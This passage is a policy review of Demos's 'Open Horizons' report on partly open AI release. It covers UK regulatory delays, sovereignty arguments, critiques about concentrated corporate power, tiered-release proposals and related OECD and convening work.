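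Regulation has stalled. According to OpenUK, the government announced an AI bill in July 2024 and had not published it by that December. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. Buyers thought this overstated the law, because copyright owners normally enforce their rights by suing, which exposes developers to lawsuits but does not amount to a ban on training.

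That September, Parliament's human rights committee called for a broad AI law with duties in proportion to risk. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Burnham then told MPs that international principles should come before a national law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had no timetable for such a law.

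The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more practical reason in December, when he told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. This is a real objection to the transparency option, because the developer of a closed model can refuse to offer it in a country whose rules it dislikes. The EU took that risk, but it has a much larger market to bargain with. The threat is weaker for open-weight models, which British users could still download from abroad.

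Some new powers may come through a cyber security law instead. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations will supply the detail. Even if Smith is right, a power to inspect companies would not settle who is liable for a modified model or which open models deserve an exemption. The UK also has few AI-specific duties from which it could exempt anyone, because it has no general AI law.

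### From safe release to growth and sovereignty

Demos published its sequel, *The Open Dividend*, in July 2025. *Open Horizons* had covered what evidence should guide a release and how to reduce the risks. The sequel focused on how Britain could gain from openness, and its subtitle described a strategy to "unlock the UK's AI potential". According to Mozilla's summary, the UK cannot outspend the United States or China but can out-collaborate them by making models, datasets, computing power and safety tools easier to obtain. Demos expected this to encourage innovation, make AI cheaper to adopt and strengthen digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Safer development was now one of several benefits. Mozilla had supported the work and may have chosen to stress the economic case, but that case also suited the government, whose Action Plan, published six months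 earlier, had put growth first.

The case for sovereignty became stronger in June 2026, when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, as *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recounts. Such an order can cut off a British hospital's access to a closed American model overnight, but it cannot disable an open-weight model that the hospital runs on its own machines.

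That protection is limited because the hospital still needs chips, electricity and people who can maintain the system, and it cannot make a foreign developer publish the next version. Public money for computing power and skills would help meet those needs, but securing future versions is harder because the leading open-weight models come from China. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief from ai@cam, calls the UK's approach fragmented and argues for a single strategy that links research, industrial policy and government purchasing.

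Copies of an open model are hard to switch off after release, whether a hospital or a criminal is running them. A government that pays for open models to gain independence therefore also has to pay for testing them before release.

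## Reception and objections to partly open release

Few public responses to *Open Horizons* can be traced. They are friendly, and most come from people connected to the report or its subject. The stronger objections come from people who were writing about AI openness in general, not responding to Demos.

### The response to the report

OpenMined had reason to welcome the report, which features its software and covers ideas it had sent to the NTIA during a consultation on open models. It also had a staff member at the workshop. In its post, *Open Horizons*, OpenMined argued that secure enclaves and retrieval could together support shared governance of AI, instead of a choice between open and closed. Its praise is weak evidence that these methods work, because it supplies them.

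OpenUK, which promotes open technology, covered the report in its December 2024 literature review, alongside surveys by the Linux Foundation and the software company Anaconda. OpenUK noted that Demos had taken its definition of openness from the Columbia Convening, and highlighted the report's call for reducing risks at every stage of building and using AI. The summary is neutral and doesn't indicate which policy options OpenUK would support.

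Casper and colleagues cited the report in their 2026 survey as a source on technical safeguards. Seger co-wrote that survey, so the citation doesn't show that the report reached researchers who didn't already know her work.

### Openness and concentrated power

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*, argue that openness alone doesn't reduce the power of a few large companies, though people often defend open AI on those grounds. When a company publishes a model, outsiders can see more of how it works, reuse it and build on it, but they don't get the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power behind it. Large technology companies also co-opted many older open-source software projects, and Widder and colleagues think that talk of open AI often helps to concentrate power further.

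The NTIA favoured open weights but thought that publishing them was unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because of constraints such as access to computing power. Its *Competition, Innovation, Research* contrasts leading universities, which had hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, with Meta, which expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024.

Open weights do create some competition among cloud companies, since any of them can host a model that its developer has published. According to *AI Openness* (2025), a primer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about 55% of the foundation models on sale through cloud companies had open weights by April 2025. The OECD's database covered 51 such companies in 11 countries. A customer who dislikes one host can often take the same model to another. However, the OECD counted models and companies, not customers,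 so a handful of firms could still have most of the business.

Demos can reply that it never relied on openness alone, since its policy options include public computing power, open data libraries and compulsory disclosure by developers of proprietary models. The first two would supply some of what Widder and colleagues find missing.

The UK's Open-Source AI Builder Fund is limited by its scale. It offers 160,000 hours of processor time, which Meta's 350,000 chips could supply in less than half an hour. The planned expansion of the AI Research Resource would help more, but it would not reduce the large companies' own computing power. None of the ten options that OpenUK lists would use competition law against the firms that own most of the chips and data centres.

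Widder and colleagues also warn that powerful companies use claims about openness, both for and against, to shape policy. A recent example is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also published by Microsoft (2026), which presents open-weight models as a way to encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit when more people run open-weight models, whoever made them. The argument may still be right, but both companies would keep their advantage if governments accepted it.

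An essay in a collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies corporate power in AI, is more hopeful about openness. *The Openness Imperative* (2024) presents meaningful openness as a challenge to the few companies that restrict access to models, data and tools, but warns that those companies could use openness as a "fake veneer" for further consolidation. That warning adds to the case against a regulatory exemption that requires only published weights.

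### Making openness depend on demonstrated safety

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is more worried about what people might do with a published model. In its report *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and reposted in February 2026, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel start from the facts that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. They add that each company judges its own releases by its own standards.

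Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had warned might help people make weapons, with DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. An updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025, and anyone could download it. As they partly concede, general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than the comparison implies. But outsiders had no common test to settle the question. The think tank repeated the complaint in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, after DeepSeek and Alibaba released further open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to a rival's.

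Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives vetted researchers access to health data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights. Bodies such as AISI would develop the thresholds and tests. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then go without them.

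Much of this is compatible with *Open Horizons*, which also seeks evidence before release and options between open and closed. The main disagreement is over what must be proved, and by whom. Under the tiered proposal, a developer must show that a release is safe enough, while a marginal-risk test measures only the added harm. Nobody can prove that a model will stay safe after others have altered it, so a strict reading of the tiered rule would hold back models that add very little to what people can already do. Demos's interest in what evidence to collect, and its option of AISI support for small developers, would make a less absolute standard easier to apply.

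Evidence doesn't establish how much risk is too much, and neither the abstract of *Open Horizons* nor OpenUK's summary specifies a level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model. Özcan and colleagues discuss two reports on AI and biology that illustrate the problem. The US National Academies of Sciences examined specialised tools for biological design, while the research institute RAND mainly examined general language models. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. A minister who read both would still have to decide whether to monitor the problem or act on it.

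Release tiers also work only if developers follow them. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, and a British or European rule would not stop people from downloading those. Demos partly accepts this in *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, which recommends that Europe prepare for the misuse of powerful models it doesn't control. It also proposes using the EU's public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to build up European developers of open-weight models. It argues that the two measures belong together because a single incident of misuse could discredit openness altogether.

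### Who controls a restricted model

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to restricted access itself. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replied to a white paper on regulating the most advanced models, a year before the Demos workshop. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that people will do no harm with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to withhold the model itself from the public and allow its use only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

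The company's staff keep the full version. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, which widens their lead over everyone else. Other groups that want power then have a strong reason to steal the weights, which are easy to copy, or to train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. He expected the most powerful technology to end up with large companies, states and thieves, while the public had only the restricted service. He would rather regulate dangerous uses, secure places such as chemical laboratories, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

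Howard developed the point in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). Companies such as OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to models through their own services and rarely publish the weights of their best ones. A law aimed at publication would barely affect them, and might even help them by burdening their open competitors. In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he accused Anthropic of widening the imbalance by letting its own staff use its best model for frontier AI research. He argued that a laboratory that wants AI progress to slow down should not use its best model that way. Chatham House has also criticised the case for closed models for overlooking centralised control, and found it telling that a detailed warning about competition came from the UK's market regulator and not from an AI policy institute.

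The best answer in *Open Horizons* is that outsiders can check a developer's power without holding a copy of the model. Enclaves, audits and compulsory disclosure would all help them do this. But Howard is right that the developer stays in charge, because a researcher with approved access still depends on the developer's permission.

Howard's alternative also has costs. Even if a well-funded group stole withheld weights, most people who might misuse them would still not have them. He expects well-meaning users, who are the large majority, to find and counter threats. That is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can often fix, but much less so for a biological weapon, because one attacker could do damage that no number of defenders could undo. Howard also argued that society had time to learn before regulating, citing a 2023 estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial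 general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks far too low given the models of 2026.

Open weights wouldn't distribute power as evenly as Howard hopes, because few people have the computing power to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Widder and colleagues identified the same problem, that people need computing power as well as permission to use a model.

### Similar ideas in other work

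The OECD's primer is the publication most similar to *Open Horizons*, but the similarity is poor evidence of influence. The two projects ran at the same time and shared an author, which is enough to explain the overlap. Seger drafted an earlier version of the primer, and an OECD working party discussed an outline in November 2023 and a draft in June 2024, the month of the Demos workshop. The final text came out in August 2025, and its reference list doesn't include *Open Horizons*.

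Like the Demos report, the OECD primer treats openness as a matter of degree. The OECD recommends measuring marginal risk. It also asks decision-makers to look for other ways to get the benefits of publishing weights, as Seger and colleagues had suggested in 2023, and for ways to reduce the risks without withholding the weights. It is more cautious about marginal risk than some supporters of that approach. It warns that the baseline can rise gradually from one release to the next, which it calls a "boiling frog" effect, and says the comparison should be one part of a wider assessment. It also calls misuse in biology and chemistry speculative, a milder judgement than Anthropic had made about Claude Opus 4 a few months earlier.

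The OECD's later work leans towards the economic case for openness, as Demos's did in *The Open Dividend*. The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7, covers innovation and national AI industries but leaves the risks to future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The paper explains why a government might fund open models, but offers very little guidance on when to withhold one.

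Legal scholars have also treated openness as a set of separate choices. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues give each component of an AI system its own spectrum of openness and examine how opening it serves some policy goals and undermines others. They thank Seger for comments, but this doesn't show that they drew on the Demos report.

Mozilla, the report's co-publisher, and Columbia University paid for a second Columbia Convening, on openness and safety, which brought more than 45 people to San Francisco in November 2024. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), conclude that openness can improve safety because independent researchers can examine models and many groups can build safeguards suited to their own communities. Seger is not a co-author, and the similarities to "Open Horizons" could come from the shared sponsor and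 the earlier convening's definition of openness.

The participants focused on developers who build products with open models. They covered accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, but left out highly capable attackers and most safeguards applied during a model's original training, such as data filtering. Their conclusion is therefore strongest for a company adding filters to a chatbot, and it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model that could help an expert attacker.

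François and colleagues found no open benchmark specifically for testing a model for child safety. The law restricts who may possess or use images of child abuse, so researchers struggle to share the data such a test might need.
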